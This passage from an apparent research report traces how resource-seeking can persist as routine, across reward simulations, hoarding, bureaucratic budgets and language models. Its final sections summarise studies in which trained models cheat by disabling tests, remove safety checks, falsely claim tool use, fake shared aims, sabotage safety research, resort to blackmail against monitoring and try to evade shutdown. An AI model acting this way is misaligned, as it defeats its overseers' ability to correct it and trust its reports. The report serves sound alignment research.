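| Has just eaten, one box open | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Hungry, has just opened a box, other box open | 0.2 | −0.005 |
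| Hungry, has just opened a box, other box closed | 0.1 | −0.005 |
| Hungry, both boxes open | −0.01 | −0.005 |
| Hungry, one box open and one closed | −0.05 | −0.005 |
| Hungry, both boxes closed | −0.02 | −0.005 |

The best reward functions rewarded opening a box in itself, even though opening one doesn't feed the agent. Agents with these reward functions ate more over their lives. They ran back and forth between the boxes, while agents rewarded only for eating mostly waited beside one box for it to close. Walking to the other box took fewer steps than waiting, which took 10 on average.

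The advantage was easier to see when agents lived for 20,000 steps and the boxes were empty for the first 10,000. Agents with the best rewards for this version opened the empty boxes anyway. When food appeared, they already knew where to go and what to do, while agents rewarded only for eating still had to learn.

The rewards help because the agent has limited time to learn. Singh and colleagues note that, with enough time and a suitable learning method, an agent rewarded only for eating would eventually learn the best behaviour too. Other limitations can also make such rewards useful. In a second environment, an agent planned every move but could see a worm only when standing on the same square, and each new worm appeared somewhere else. Agents rewarded only for eating averaged 1.1 worms in 10,000 steps, because they kept returning to places where they had found worms before. Agents that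 moved at random averaged 60.5, and agents rewarded both for eating and for doing things they hadn't done recently averaged 408.7.

Valuing a means too highly can be as harmful as not valuing it. *Where Do Rewards Come From?* (Singh, Lewis and Barto, 2009) describes a grid with food in one corner and water in another. Drinking added nothing to fitness, but a thirsty agent couldn't eat. Every set of rewards that did better than rewarding food alone penalized thirst, and the best penalty was 0.04. Under some other rewards, agents valued not being thirsty so highly that they drank far more often and ate too little.

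The learned value of a token fades when the token repeatedly leads to nothing, but such an inherited reward doesn't depend on the animal's experience, so it can persist even if it never benefits the animal. That would explain why a jay hides stones. But Singh and colleagues simulated opening boxes, exploring and drinking, not storing. Their results show that selection could favour a taste for storing, but not that the jay's taste evolved this way.

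### Hoarding in people

Hoarding disorder is the clearest human case of accumulation without use. People with it find it very hard to part with possessions, whatever their value, and the resulting clutter makes their living space difficult to use. Most also acquire things they don't need.

*Prevalence of Hoarding Disorder* (2019), a meta-analysis of 11 studies covering 53,378 people, all in developed countries, estimated that 2.5 percent of working-age adults have the disorder. Jeong, Yon and colleagues, in *Global prevalence of obsessive-compulsive and related disorders*, found prevalence estimates ranging from 0.98 to 5.81 percent.

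Hoarding runs in families. Twin studies attribute 26 to 49 percent of the variation in adults' hoarding symptoms to genes, according to *Meta-analysis of genome-wide association studies of hoarding symptoms in 27,651 individuals* (Strom, Smit and colleagues, 2022). Strom and colleagues found no individual genetic variant reliably linked to the symptoms, and they describe the causes of the disorder as largely unknown.

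Birds store more when their habitat is poor, but studies of twins and family income give little support to the idea that people hoard because they have known scarcity. Twin studies test this idea indirectly, because twins who grow up together share their family's poverty or wealth. Such shared circumstances explained almost none of the variation in hoarding among adults, but 22 percent among 15-year-old girls. *Prevalence, Comorbidity and Heritability of Hoarding Symptoms in Adolescence* found that Swedish 15-year-olds with and without serious hoarding symptoms had parents with similar incomes.

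Childhood poverty therefore doesn't look like a major cause in these populations, although few of the families are likely to have gone hungry. Threats that affect only one twin, such as a burglary or losing a job, could still matter. They would fall within the remaining 51 to 74 percent of the variation in adults, which comes from individual circumstances and measurement error.

Other explanations concern how people think about their possessions. Smith, Nathwani and colleagues, in *Beliefs about possessions associated with Hoarding Disorder*, point to substantial evidence that people's beliefs about their possessions are important for understanding and treating the disorder. For example, a man may keep every newspaper because he is convinced he will need one someday. Problems with attention are also common among people who hoard and might make it harder to sort things and decide what to throw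 away. These beliefs and attention problems could also result from hoarding or share its causes.

This evidence doesn't show that hoarding disorder is a human form of food storing. A jay hides food, remembers where it is and comes back to eat it, while a person with the disorder may fill a room with things that nobody will use again. The disorder's central difficulty is discarding things, which food storing doesn't require. Only 38 percent of the Swedish teenagers with serious symptoms acquired things excessively.

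The genetic evidence doesn't settle whether humans evolved an urge to store. Heritability measures how far genes explain the differences between people, so it is a poor guide to traits that everyone shares. Nearly everyone inherits two eyes, but the heritability of having two eyes is close to zero, because the few people without them have mostly lost one through accident or illness. If selection had given all humans an urge to store, twin studies could miss it. And even if hoarding is partly heritable, the genes involved might affect attention or anxiety rather than an urge to store.

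An inherited urge to store food would also be much narrower than a general desire to accumulate, because stored food meets one need, while the money, land and influence that people accumulate serve many. Jays and people are only distantly related, so similar behaviour is weak evidence of a shared inheritance. Learning or prudence could lead people to accumulate without any inherited urge to store.

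## Organizations: routines and growing budgets

Organizations accumulate resources too. A government agency may get more money and staff every year for decades, long after the officials who first argued for them have retired. Someone may be planning that growth each year, or staff may be following a routine, drawing up each budget much as they drew up the last. A budget is closer to power than a jay's store of peanuts is, because it can pay for staff, equipment, favours to allies or a reserve against bad years.

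### Routines as stored solutions

Richard Cyert and James March argued in *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (1963) that firms rarely look for the best option. When a problem comes up, managers search until they find a good enough solution, and the firm keeps it as a standard procedure until it stops working. One department store they studied priced ordinary goods by dividing the cost by 0.6 and moving to the nearest price ending in 95 cents, so an item that cost the store $12 sold for $19.95. Rules of this kind predicted 188 of 197 sampled prices to the cent.

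In *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change* (1982), Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter use "routine" for any regular and predictable pattern in a firm's behaviour, and compare routines to genes. Levitt and March write in *Organizational Learning* (1988) that organizations learn by turning inferences from their history into routines. People can keep following a routine after the inference behind it has been forgotten. A buyer who joins the department store years later learns to divide by 0.6, but may never hear why the number is 0.6, and so can't tell when that reason no longer applies.

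### A routine that two people share

In *Organizational Routines Are Stored as Procedural Memory*, Cohen and Bacdayan (1994) had pairs of people develop routines in a card game. *Routines, Hierarchies of Problems, Procedural Behaviour* (Egidi, 1994) describes the game's rules and reports a repeat of the experiment with 32 pairs, in which each pair played 40 hands.

The game uses the two, three and four of a red suit and of a black suit. Each player holds one card, two cards lie face down, one lies face up, and one lies face up on a spot called the target. The players take turns either swapping their card for one on the board or passing. The goal is to get the red two onto the target. One player may replace the target card only with a card of the same colour, and the other only with a card of the same number. They can't tell each other their plans, and the pair earns more the faster they finish.

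Suppose the black four is on the target. The colour player can replace it with the black two, which the number player then replaces with the red two. Or the number player can replace it with the red four, which the colour player then replaces with the red two. If the colour player holds the black two and the number player holds the red two, the first route takes two moves. A pair that sticks to the second route needs at least five, because the number player has to give up the red two and find the red four.

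With practice, pairs of players developed repeated sequences of moves, and they sometimes kept to a learned routine even when a better one was available. Cohen and Bacdayan argue that each player stores part of the routine in procedural memory, the largely automatic memory for how to do things, which also underlies individual habits.

Egidi adds that players explored only some of the possible strategies. At the start of a hand, the hidden cards could lie in any of six arrangements, too many for most people to plan for. Players instead learned a few personal rules, such as laying a card face up when the partner seems to need it. Neither player has to know the whole routine, so a pair can work in a way that nobody designed.

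Players in this game may have a reason to stick to a worse routine. A player who notices the shorter route can't tell the other player about it, and switching alone may confuse the other player and slow them both down. Shared routines may therefore be harder to change than individual habits, even when some of the people involved see a better way. The game doesn't show whether this is also true in an office, where people can discuss a change.

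### When following the rule becomes the purpose

In *Bureaucratic Structure and Personality* (1940), the sociologist Robert Merton described how officials can come to value rules for their own sake. An office works reliably only if its staff follow procedure, so it trains them to do so and rewards them with steady promotion and a pension. In time, their attachment to the rules can displace the purpose the rules served, which Merton called the displacement of goals. His account of rules closely resembles Mill's account of money.

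Merton's best-known example is Bernt Balchen, the Norwegian-born pilot who flew Admiral Byrd over the South Pole. The US Department of Labor ruled that Balchen couldn't become a citizen because he had not lived in the country continuously for five years. He had been away with Byrd's expedition, on a ship under the American flag.

The example illustrates goal displacement more than it tests it. The officials may have come to value the rule for its own sake, or they may have reasoned that applying it would not get them into trouble. Enforcing a residence rule also brings the office no resources. Goal displacement would lead to growth only if officials came to value a rule about resources, such as "spend the whole grant" or "ask for a little more than last year".

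### An official who wants the largest budget

William Niskanen's *The Peculiar Economics of Bureaucracy* (1968) set out the best-known economic theory of why government bureaus get too big, and his book *Bureaucracy and Representative Government* (1971) developed it. Routine plays no part in the theory. A bureau supplies a service to a sponsor, such as a legislature, and offers a single package of output for a single budget, so the sponsor has to take all of it or none.

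Suppose the sponsor values Q units of the service at B = 100Q − Q², and producing them costs C = 60Q.

| Output | Value to the sponsor | Cost | Value minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1,600 | 1,200 | 400 |
| 40 | 2,400 | 2,400 | 0 |
| 50 | 2,500 | 3,000 | −500 |

At output Q, an extra unit is worth 100 − 2Q to the sponsor and costs 60, so the efficient output is 20. But the head of the bureau wants the largest budget that the sponsor will grant and that covers the bureau's costs. The sponsor would pay at most 2,500, for 50 units, but those would cost 3,000 to produce. The bureau therefore produces 40 units for 2,400, which just covers their cost. The second 20 units cost 1,200 and are worth only 800, and this loss of 400 cancels the sponsor's gain from the first 20.

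The bureau produces too many units, but an auditor would find nothing wrong because it produces each one as cheaply as possible. If the cost fell to 40 per unit, the bureau would produce 50 units, receive 2,500 and need only 2,000 to cover its costs. Niskanen called the other 500 "fat" and did not expect the bureau to help find it.

His reason for assuming that officials want large budgets is a case of instrumental convergence. He argued that salary, perquisites, reputation, power and patronage all tend to rise with the budget, and that even an official who cares only about the public interest needs money to change anything.

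The model assumes that the head of the bureau maximizes deliberately, because he or she has to judge how much the sponsor would pay for each possible package. It is also better at explaining why a budget is too large than why it keeps growing. The bureau in the example stays at 40 units until demand or costs change. If the sponsor's valuation rises to 110Q − Q², the efficient output goes from 20 to 25 and the bureau's from 40 to 50, but the model does not explain why demand would rise.

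### What officials seem to want

Niskanen later revised the motive he attributed to officials. His former student Weimer recalls in *The Synergy of Practice and Theory* (2013) that Niskanen was troubled that the bureaus in his model, in the most common case, produced too much but wasted nothing. In 1975 he proposed that officials care about the gap between their budget and the lowest cost of doing the work. Civil servants can't keep that money, so they take it as perks, including not having to manage very hard.

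Patrick Dunleavy, a British political scientist, doubted that senior officials gain much from a large budget. Dollery and Hamburger (1995) explain his reasoning in *The Dunleavy and Niskanen Models of Bureaucracy*. Senior officials do most of the work of winning a larger budget, but their juniors get a disproportionate share of the benefits. Much of the money may also pass straight through the bureau. If an agency pays out $10 billion in pensions and spends $100 million on running itself, another $1 billion in pensions brings its managers more scrutiny but hardly any more salary or comfort.

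Dunleavy expected senior officials to shape their bureaus instead. They would prefer small units that advise ministers on policy, and would hand routine management and service delivery to someone else. An ambitious official might therefore shrink the organization on purpose to gain influence, and a study that measures only budgets would miss this power-seeking.

*The Budget-Maximizing Bureaucrat* (1991), a collection edited by André Blais and Stéphane Dion, appraised Niskanen's theory after two decades. Weimer cites the collection for tests of the theory and calls the record mixed. The theory is hard to test because its predictions depend on how closely the sponsor supervises the bureau, and the 1975 revision made testing harder. Niskanen conceded in 1991 that some officials are zealots for whatever their bureau produces.

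Surveys provide little support for the theory. In research that Julie Dolan conducted in 1996, senior US officials were more frugal than the public (Government Executive, 2002). Of 15 government programs, they preferred more spending only on the environment and foreign aid. Fewer than 10 percent wanted to spend more on Social Security, compared with 47 percent of the public. But an official who thinks the government spends too much may still think her own office gets too little.

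Dollery and Hamburger tested both theories on Australian federal bureaus between 1982–83 and 1991–92. The number of bureaus rose from 142 to 163, as 67 opened and 46 closed. Total staff fell from 248,138 to 230,030, mostly because work moved to corporations outside the budget.

Bureaus that survived the decade tended to grow. After Dollery and Hamburger set aside the ten largest and the ten smallest, average staff in the other 72 rose from 317 to 371, or 17 percent. That fits Niskanen's theory, but officials in the rest of the system evidently couldn't make their bureaus grow. The evidence for Dunleavy's theory was no better, since only 15 of the 67 new bureaus clearly resulted from splitting policy work from delivery, and bureaus that spent most of their money on themselves grew no faster than others.

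Dollery and Hamburger think both theories overrate officials' power. Staffing shifted from defence toward regulation, taxation and social services, about as one would expect under a Labor government trying to hold down total spending.

### Budgeting by percentage

Otto Davis, Michael Dempster and Aaron Wildavsky offered a much simpler account in *A Theory of the Budgetary Process* (1966). They studied 56 US agencies outside defence from 1947 to 1963 and found that simple rules fitted most of the figures well. In the simplest version,

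request = a × last year's grant

grant = b × request

with a random disturbance added to each. The percentages a and b differ between agencies but stay the same for years at a time.

Suppose an agency always asks for 10 percent more than it got last year and Congress always approves 95 percent of the request. A grant of $100 million leads to a request for $110 million and a new grant of $104.5 million. At 4.5 percent growth a year, the budget doubles in 16 years. This happens as long as both sides keep following their rules, even if nobody estimates what the agency's work is worth or wants the agency to be twice as large.

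This is the amortized version of budget growth. Last year's grant stores the result of earlier bargaining, so officials and legislators can leave most of it alone and argue about small changes to it. Such rules also keep changes small, so people can easily reverse one that turns out badly, and everyone knows roughly what to expect.

These rules don't explain why budgets rise, however. If Congress approved only 90 percent of the same requests, the grant would shrink by 1 percent a year. The grant grows only if a × b is greater than 1, and something other than the routine has to explain why it is. Davis and his colleagues also found years in which an agency's percentages shifted abruptly, so outside events could reset them.

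A good fit also doesn't prove that anyone was following a rule without thinking. Most budgets change little from one year to the next, so last year's figure predicts them well under almost any theory of how officials decide. An official who wants 4.5 percent more and expects a 5 percent cut should ask for 10 percent more, so planning could produce exactly the figures in the example. Wildavsky had earlier interviewed budget officials and found plenty of such strategy, including requests padded in expectation of cuts (*The Politics of the Budgetary Process*, 1964).

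Two of the three, Dempster and Wildavsky, returned to growth in *Modelling the U.S. Federal Spending Process*. They attribute the expansion of the public sector to short-term political and economic forces, and speculate about its long-term effects when bureaucratic processes adapt slowly. On that view, a war or a recession might raise spending, and routine would then keep it from falling back.

### The last week of September

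When an agency's next budget is based on its current one, the agency has a reason not to return unspent money. Most US agencies also lose whatever they haven't committed by the end of the fiscal year on September 30. Liebman and Mahoney (2017) found in *Do Expiring Budgets Lead to Wasteful Year-End Spending?* that federal agencies spent 4.9 times as much on purchases in the last week of the year as in an average week during the rest of the year.

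The 2013 version of Liebman and Mahoney's paper covers 14.6 million contracts, worth $2.6 trillion, from 2004 to 2009. The last week of the fiscal year had 8.7 percent of the spending, compared with the 1.9 percent it would have had at an even pace. The rush was strongest for things like building repairs, office furniture and computers, which an agency can buy at almost any time.

Liebman and Mahoney also examined the official ratings of 686 large information technology projects. The ratings combine cost, punctuality and a judgment by the agency's chief information officer. The odds of a lower rating were 2.2 to 5.6 times as high for projects that began in the last week of the fiscal year as for other projects.

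Liebman and Mahoney explain this apparent bad habit with a model in which agencies plan sensibly. An agency that can't foresee its needs keeps some money back. If it reserves $2 million for an epidemic that never arrives, then in September it does better to buy new carpets than to return the money, even if the carpets are a poor use of public funds. A former procurement officer on the West Coast told Liebman and Mahoney that every September 30 at 9 p.m. he got a call from the East, where the fiscal year had just ended. The call was a yearly routine, but the caller made it deliberately, to find out whether the officer could use some money in the three hours he had left.

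The Department of Justice is a partial test because it can carry unused technology money into the next year. Its technology spending did not surge in September, and quality did not drop. Rules about unused money therefore seem to matter more than a general culture of spending, although the quality result comes from one agency and a small number of contracts.

The comparison still can't separate planning from routine, since staff who had worked under the carry-over rule for years would have developed different routines. A better test would follow an agency that had just gained the right to carry money over. The rush should stop in the first September if its staff had been rushing only to avoid losing money, but take longer to fade if they had been rushing out of routine, like the heavily trained rats that kept pressing for food they disliked.

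### Routine, ambition or selection

Selection among organizations could also produce growth, even if nobody is ambitious and no routine changes. For example, two groups of agencies might start with equal budgets. Agencies in the first group ask for 10 percent more every year, those in the second ask for the same amount as last year, and the legislature approves 95 percent of every request. After 10 years the first group has 72 percent of the money, and after 20 years it has 87 percent. Nelson and Winter described a similar process in markets, where profitable firms expand and their routines come to govern more of the industry.

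In Australia, the selection of bureaus seems to have depended on politics. Several of the bureaus that closed had served policies of the previous government, and 23 of the new ones took on largely new functions. If selection had favored routines for seeking more money, the bureaus that closed would have been less aggressive in asking for it than those that survived, but Dollery and Hamburger didn't report whether they were.

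The public may also have wanted more from government. Kiewiet notes in *Bureaucrats and Budgetary Outcomes* that many early observers welcomed the growth of the public sector as a result of rising affluence and the desire for social progress. An agency that grows because more people need its services isn't accumulating resources in the sense relevant to this report.

On balance, routine best explains why an agency's budget this year looks so much like last year's, and politics best explains which agencies grow. Ambition surely plays some part, but neither Niskanen's account of it nor Dunleavy's has predicted well which bureaus expand. Under the percentage rules, an organization can double in size without anyone planning it. It is much less certain that any real agency has doubled this way, because budget figures don't show what the people who set them were thinking.

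Better evidence would come from cases where the explanations predict different things. If ambition drives growth, requests should slow when officials' pay and rank stop depending on the size of their bureau, or when the head is about to retire. If routine drives it, requests should continue at the old percentage even after the agency's workload has collapsed. If selection drives it, each agency's percentages could stay constant for decades while the total rose, because the agencies with high percentages made up a growing share of it. New agencies would be especially informative because they have no previous grant to start from, so their first requests must come from someone's judgment or from a routine the staff brought from their last employer.

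## Language models: reasoning trained into reflex

The department store buyer who divides by 0.6 without knowing why has a rule but not the reasoning behind it. Developers of language models create much the same situation. Many current models write out their reasoning, which researchers call a chain of thought, before they answer. This improves the answers, but models generate text one token (a word or part of one) at a time, so the extra text makes answers slower and more expensive. Developers therefore also train models to skip the reasoning and answer directly. These methods remove reasoning deliberately, whereas in Kokotajlo's forecast, training gradually removes a model's reasoning about resources as a side effect.

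### How the reasoning comes out

In the basic procedure, a developer has the model answer many questions with written reasoning, keeps the answers that seem right, deletes the reasoning, and trains the model to produce each remaining answer directly from its question.

Suppose a developer asks a model how many pencils a shop has left if it had seven boxes of 12 and sold 15. The model works through the question four times. Three chains of thought go from 84 to 69, and the fourth contains an error and ends at 72. If the developer knows the right answer, they can check the model's answers against it. Otherwise, they can keep the answer that most of the chains agree on. Either way, the training example is the question followed by only "69". After thousands of such examples, the model should also be able to answer new questions of this kind without writing out its reasoning first.

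This is amortized optimization, with the questions as situations and the surviving answers as solutions. Suppose the reasoning takes 500 tokens per question, and preparing the examples and training on them takes as much compute as generating 50 million tokens. Skipping the reasoning saves that much compute after 100,000 questions.

### From stored instructions to stored reasoning

An early version of the idea stored instructions instead of reasoning. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), Askell, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic wrote a long prompt of example conversations with a helpful, honest and harmless assistant. They then trained a model to behave without the prompt as the original behaved with it, by reducing

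loss = KL(p_old(X | C) ‖ p_new(X))

where C is the prompt, X is any text that might follow, and KL measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are. They called this context distillation.

Yu, Xu and colleagues (2024) applied the four steps to reasoning in *Distilling System 2 into System 1*, whose title uses psychologists' terms for slow and fast thinking. They kept answers on which several of the model's attempts agreed. The method worked for several kinds of task but not for mathematical problems that needed a long chain of thought.

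Deng, Choi and Shieber had more success with arithmetic by deleting the reasoning gradually. In *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT* (2024), they first trained a model on complete chains of thought, then removed more tokens as training went on. If a chain has 40 tokens and the schedule removes eight in each pass through the data, the whole chain is gone after five passes. Abrupt changes made training unstable, so they sometimes removed a few extra tokens at random. GPT-2 Small, a tiny model by current standards, learned to multiply two nine-digit numbers with up to 99 percent accuracy without writing any steps. With ordinary training, it could not get beyond four-digit numbers.

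A model that answers without writing out its steps may still be doing the computation internally. *Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought* (2026) analyses a problem in which a network must determine whether the number of ones among certain bits is odd or even. With 16 bits, a chain of thought that adds one bit at a time needs 15 steps. A network can instead combine the bits in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on, finishing in four rounds by doing each round's work in parallel.

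Newer methods train a model on its own outputs. In *Masked Self-Distillation* (2026), one copy of the model receives a full chain of thought, while a second copy receives only the end of it, or none, and learns to match the first. *General Decision Models* (2026) describes a method for questions with a fixed set of answers. If a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.6 before reasoning and 0.9 after, training moves the first probability toward 0.9.

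In two other papers, the resulting models were less flexible. *NaturalThoughts* (2025) reports that models trained only on final answers were much faster but couldn't use extra time to reason, even when instructed to. Training on a mixture of examples with and without reasoning avoided this problem. In *Learning through Internalization* (2026), a network learned to track a simple machine through 25 changes of state. As the researchers removed more of its written steps, it became less accurate on inputs unlike those in training.

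### Storing a means along with the answer

The same procedure could store an instrumental strategy. Suppose an AI agent doing office tasks on a computer often reasons in writing that administrator rights would help, requests them, and finishes the job. Its developer deletes the reasoning from the successful runs and retrains the agent on what remains. If the agent requested the rights in 90 of 100 successful runs, the training examples contain 90 requests and no reasons for them. The retrained agent might then request the rights in jobs where they don't help, without mentioning them in its written reasoning.

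The agent might also learn to be selective. In the other ten runs, it didn't request the rights, and if those jobs look different from the rest, it can learn the exceptions along with the rule. The outcome depends on how often the rights were useless in the original jobs and how easily the agent can recognize such cases.

An experiment on cheating shows how a bad method can get through the selection step. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) gave models arithmetic puzzles as two computer files, one for the solution and one containing a test of it. A model could solve the puzzle, or cheat by rewriting the files so that the test passed anyway. They collected about 16,000 solutions from o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, and kept the 15,599 that passed the test. In about 1.2 percent of these, fewer than 200, o4-mini had cheated.

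They trained smaller models on this collection, and at first the models almost never cheated. The researchers then applied reinforcement learning that rewarded passing the test, and most of the models began to cheat within 100 steps. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct eventually cheated on 96 percent of the puzzles, although it had not learned to cheat during reinforcement learning without the earlier examples. It nearly always cheated by disabling the test. A smaller model that had discovered cheating by itself changed the puzzle's target number instead, so the examples seem to have taught a particular way of cheating as well as a willingness to cheat.

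Llama3.1-8B hardly cheated, with or without the examples, so not every model picks up the habit. The examples also included summaries of o4-mini's reasoning, so the experiment doesn't test what happens when developers delete that reasoning. But it does show that selecting examples by their results can also select a method nobody wanted, and that a tendency can remain almost invisible until something rewards it. It doesn't show whether such a tendency can develop into a desire for control.

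### When a narrow habit spreads

In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code. The users hadn't asked for the security flaws, and the answers didn't mention them. The model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), Dubiński, Betley and colleagues report that 20 percent of its answers were misaligned, or 65 percent when the questions resembled coding tasks.

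The original experiment had two control models, one of which was trained on secure code. The other was trained on the same insecure code, but the users in its examples had requested it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching. Neither control became broadly misaligned in these tests, so the flaws in the code were not enough to cause the change. It mattered that the assistant had apparently inserted them without telling the user.

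Later experiments trained models on reward hacking, earning a reward by exploiting a flaw in how success is measured, instead of insecure code. For *School of Reward Hacks* (2025), Taylor, Chua and colleagues collected more than 1,000 examples of an assistant gaming the evaluation of small, harmless tasks, such as writing a poem or a simple function. After training on them, GPT-4.1 also wrote about establishing a dictatorship and tried to evade shutdown, though none of the examples involved ruling people or avoiding shutdown.

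Those models copied examples written by others. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic used reinforcement learning to train models on coding tasks taken from the company's own training, where cheating was possible. Models that learned to cheat went on to sabotage safety research, cooperate with malicious actors and pretend to share their developers' aims. Further safety training on conversations eliminated the misconduct in tests that resembled a chat, but up to 70 percent of it remained in tests where the model acted on its own.

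Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, reproduced the effect in the open model Llama-3.3-70B. They gave it 103 programming problems with deliberately wrong tests, so an honest solution would fail. The model could pass by ending the program before the tests ran or by writing the expected answers into its code, and its instructions hinted at these tricks. Jose and Stastny also trained the model on a version of the problems with the loopholes closed.

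Three tests measured misconduct. In the first, an automated auditor put the model in a range of tempting situations. In the second, the model could use blackmail to stop a company from installing a system that would monitor the model. In the third, the model played a trading assistant whose role, returns and influence would grow if one more human manager were caught breaking the rules, and it could invent a violation. Misconduct across these tests rose as the model learned to cheat, but not in training runs where it never learned to. Eight of the ten measures in the summary score come from the auditor, so the score is weak evidence about influence in particular.

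Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) found a more limited spread in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. They studied a version of the reasoning model o3-mini that had learned to cheat on about 80 percent of its programming tasks. It scored 0 percent on their main test of misconduct. But it was more likely than a version trained with a stricter grader to remove safety checks that got in the way of its task, and to claim to have used tools it didn't have.

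In the main test, Wang and colleagues counted an answer as misaligned if it showed malicious intent to harm or control people, or promoted something illegal or unethical. They did not count a mere wish for more power, which is the tendency that matters most here. A model could therefore have come to want more power and still have scored 0 percent, although nothing they report shows that this one did.

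### A learned means or a learned character?

A model might resist shutdown because training taught it that staying in operation is useful. It might also resist because training taught it to act like a certain kind of character, such as a fictional villain who wants power, whether or not power was ever useful to the model. The evidence from these experiments favours the second explanation.

Wang and colleagues compared GPT-4o's internal activity before and after training on bad advice and found that a pattern associated with toxic characters had become more active. Strengthening this pattern in the original model made it misbehave, and weakening it in the retrained models reduced their misconduct. Training on a few hundred harmless examples also reversed the change. For a model trained on insecure code, 200 examples were enough to suppress the misconduct completely.

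Changing how the cheating is described also has a large effect. In inoculation prompting, developers tell the model during training that cheating is acceptable. Jose and Stastny's model still learned to cheat under this prompting, but its misconduct elsewhere stayed close to that of models that had never learned to cheat. MacDiarmid and colleagues reported that inoculation reduced misconduct by 75 to 90 percent. The cheating earned the same reward with or without permission, so if the misconduct had spread because the model learned that getting around controls is useful, permission should not have made so much difference. The result makes more sense if cheating suggests a dishonest character only when it is unapproved.

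This remedy does not always work. According to Jose and Stastny, Golechha and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute found no measurable benefit from inoculation in the models they tested. Jose and Stastny also tried to teach their model the same idea in advance by training it on about 56,000 synthetic documents that described cheating as compatible with good behaviour. The model then described cheating favourably, even when challenged, but after it learned to cheat, it behaved worse than models that hadn't been trained on the documents.

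Misconduct can also depend on cues from training, much as a habit does. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on a mixture of insecure code and harmless conversations. When insecure code made up a fifth of the mixture, less than 0.4 percent of the model's answers to ordinary questions were misaligned. When the researchers told it to format its answers like Python code, the rate was 22.3 percent. In another experiment, a fifth of the training examples were fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers to someone bored on a road trip, but 8.7 percent of its answers to someone bored on a fishing trip were misaligned.

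The control with insecure code for teaching had a similar weakness. When Dubiński and colleagues added a note about preparing class material to their questions, GPT-4.1 models trained on that code gave misaligned answers 7.1 percent of the time. GPT-4o models trained on the same examples did so only 0.3 percent of the time.

Dubiński and colleagues also tested the effect of deleting reasoning. They told Qwen3-32B to answer trivia questions wrongly as a game and trained DeepSeek-V3.1 on the results. They then tested DeepSeek-V3.1 with its reasoning switched off and the game's instructions in its prompt.

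| What DeepSeek-V3.1 learned from | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| answers that Qwen3-32B gave without reasoning | 18.4% |
| answers that it gave after reasoning, with the reasoning deleted | 6.3% |
| the same answers with the reasoning included | 3.1% |

The reasoning often gave an innocent explanation for the wrong answer, which was that the user wanted one. Deleting the reasoning removed that explanation, which may be why models trained without it misbehaved more often. The difference between 6.3 and 3.1 percent is small and comes from three models of each kind. With differently worded instructions, both kinds behaved almost like the untrained model. Still, this is the most direct evidence here that deleting the reasons for an act can change what a model learns from it, in this case for the worse.

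### Instrumental answers that became rarer

If reinforcement learning generally made language models seek power, their answers should show more power-seeking as training continues. Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026) looked for this pattern in *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*. They studied OLMo-3-7B-Think, an open model whose developers released versions from many stages of training. The model learned first from examples, then from pairs of better and worse answers, and finally through reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics and programming.

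At 16 points in this training, Alparslan and colleagues gave the model the 76 prompts of InstrumentalEval, a 2025 benchmark by He and colleagues. The prompts cover evading shutdown, hacking computer systems, self-replication, hiding unwanted behaviour, strategically appearing to share people's aims, and deception. GPT-4o scored each answer from 0 to 1, and the researchers counted answers scoring at least 0.5 as instrumental.

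| Stage of training | Instrumental answers | Number out of 76 |
|---|---|---|
| After learning from examples | 25.0% | 19 |
| After learning from pairs of answers | 38.2% | 29 |
| Reinforcement learning, step 200 | 46.1% | 35 |
| Reinforcement learning, step 800 | 22.4% | 17 |
| Reinforcement learning, step 1,375 | 17.1% | 13 |
| Final model | 11.8% | 9 |

The drop from 25.0 to 11.8 percent was statistically significant at the 5 percent level. A larger model in the same family fell from 35.5 to 22.4 percent between the same two stages. Most of the earlier rise happened before reinforcement learning began, so the peak at step 200 is weak evidence that reinforcement learning made the model more instrumental, even temporarily.

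The exact percentages depend a good deal on which model judges the answers. When Gemini 2.0 Flash, a Google model, scored the same answers, it agreed with GPT-4o about 69 percent of the time on average. Agreement was 88 percent for the final model but only 55 percent at the peak, little better than the 50 percent expected from coin tosses. Alparslan and colleagues also limited each response to 1,024 tokens. A reasoning model can use that many before it reaches its answer, so the limit could have cut off part of the later versions' responses if they reasoned at greater length.

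They ruled out one simple alternative explanation, that the model had just become better at recognizing the openly harmful terms used in forty-one of the prompts. The drop from the first stage to the last stayed the same after they removed the part of the scores that tracked this wording.

The result counts against the idea that any reinforcement learning pushes a language model toward power. It counts less against the argument that training strengthens whatever strategies helped to earn reward. Acquiring money or avoiding shutdown does not help an agent solve a geometry problem, so training on geometry is unlikely to teach it a preference for either. A fairer test would follow a model through training on long tasks in which extra resources often help.

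InstrumentalEval also scores what a model writes rather than what it does. One prompt puts the model in charge of a climate change conference that influential sceptics may disrupt, and asks whether it would consider subtle approaches, including steps that people might not notice. A model would get the same score whether it suggested such steps out of habit, because it had worked out that they would help, or because the prompt had nearly asked for them.

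### What would show a stored tendency

If a model seeks power just as much with its written reasoning switched off, that would suggest a stored tendency. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 answer without a chain of thought, so the experiments with insecure code and reward hacking already show that misconduct, including talk of dictatorship, doesn't require one. But a network may plan without writing anything, as the Sokoban agent did, so this test can't rule out planning.

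The other sign would be that a model seeks power whether or not power is useful, much as the heavily trained rats pressed for food they no longer wanted. Suppose researchers give the office agent some jobs in which administrator rights help and others in which it can see that they don't, and let it reason in only half of each. Different sources of the requests would then produce different patterns:

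| Source of the requests | Rights useful, reasoning on | Rights useless, reasoning on | Rights useful, reasoning off | Rights useless, reasoning off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written reasoning | often | rarely | rarely | rarely |
| Planning inside the network | often | rarely | often | rarely |
| Stored tendency | often | less often, if reasoning corrects it | often | often |

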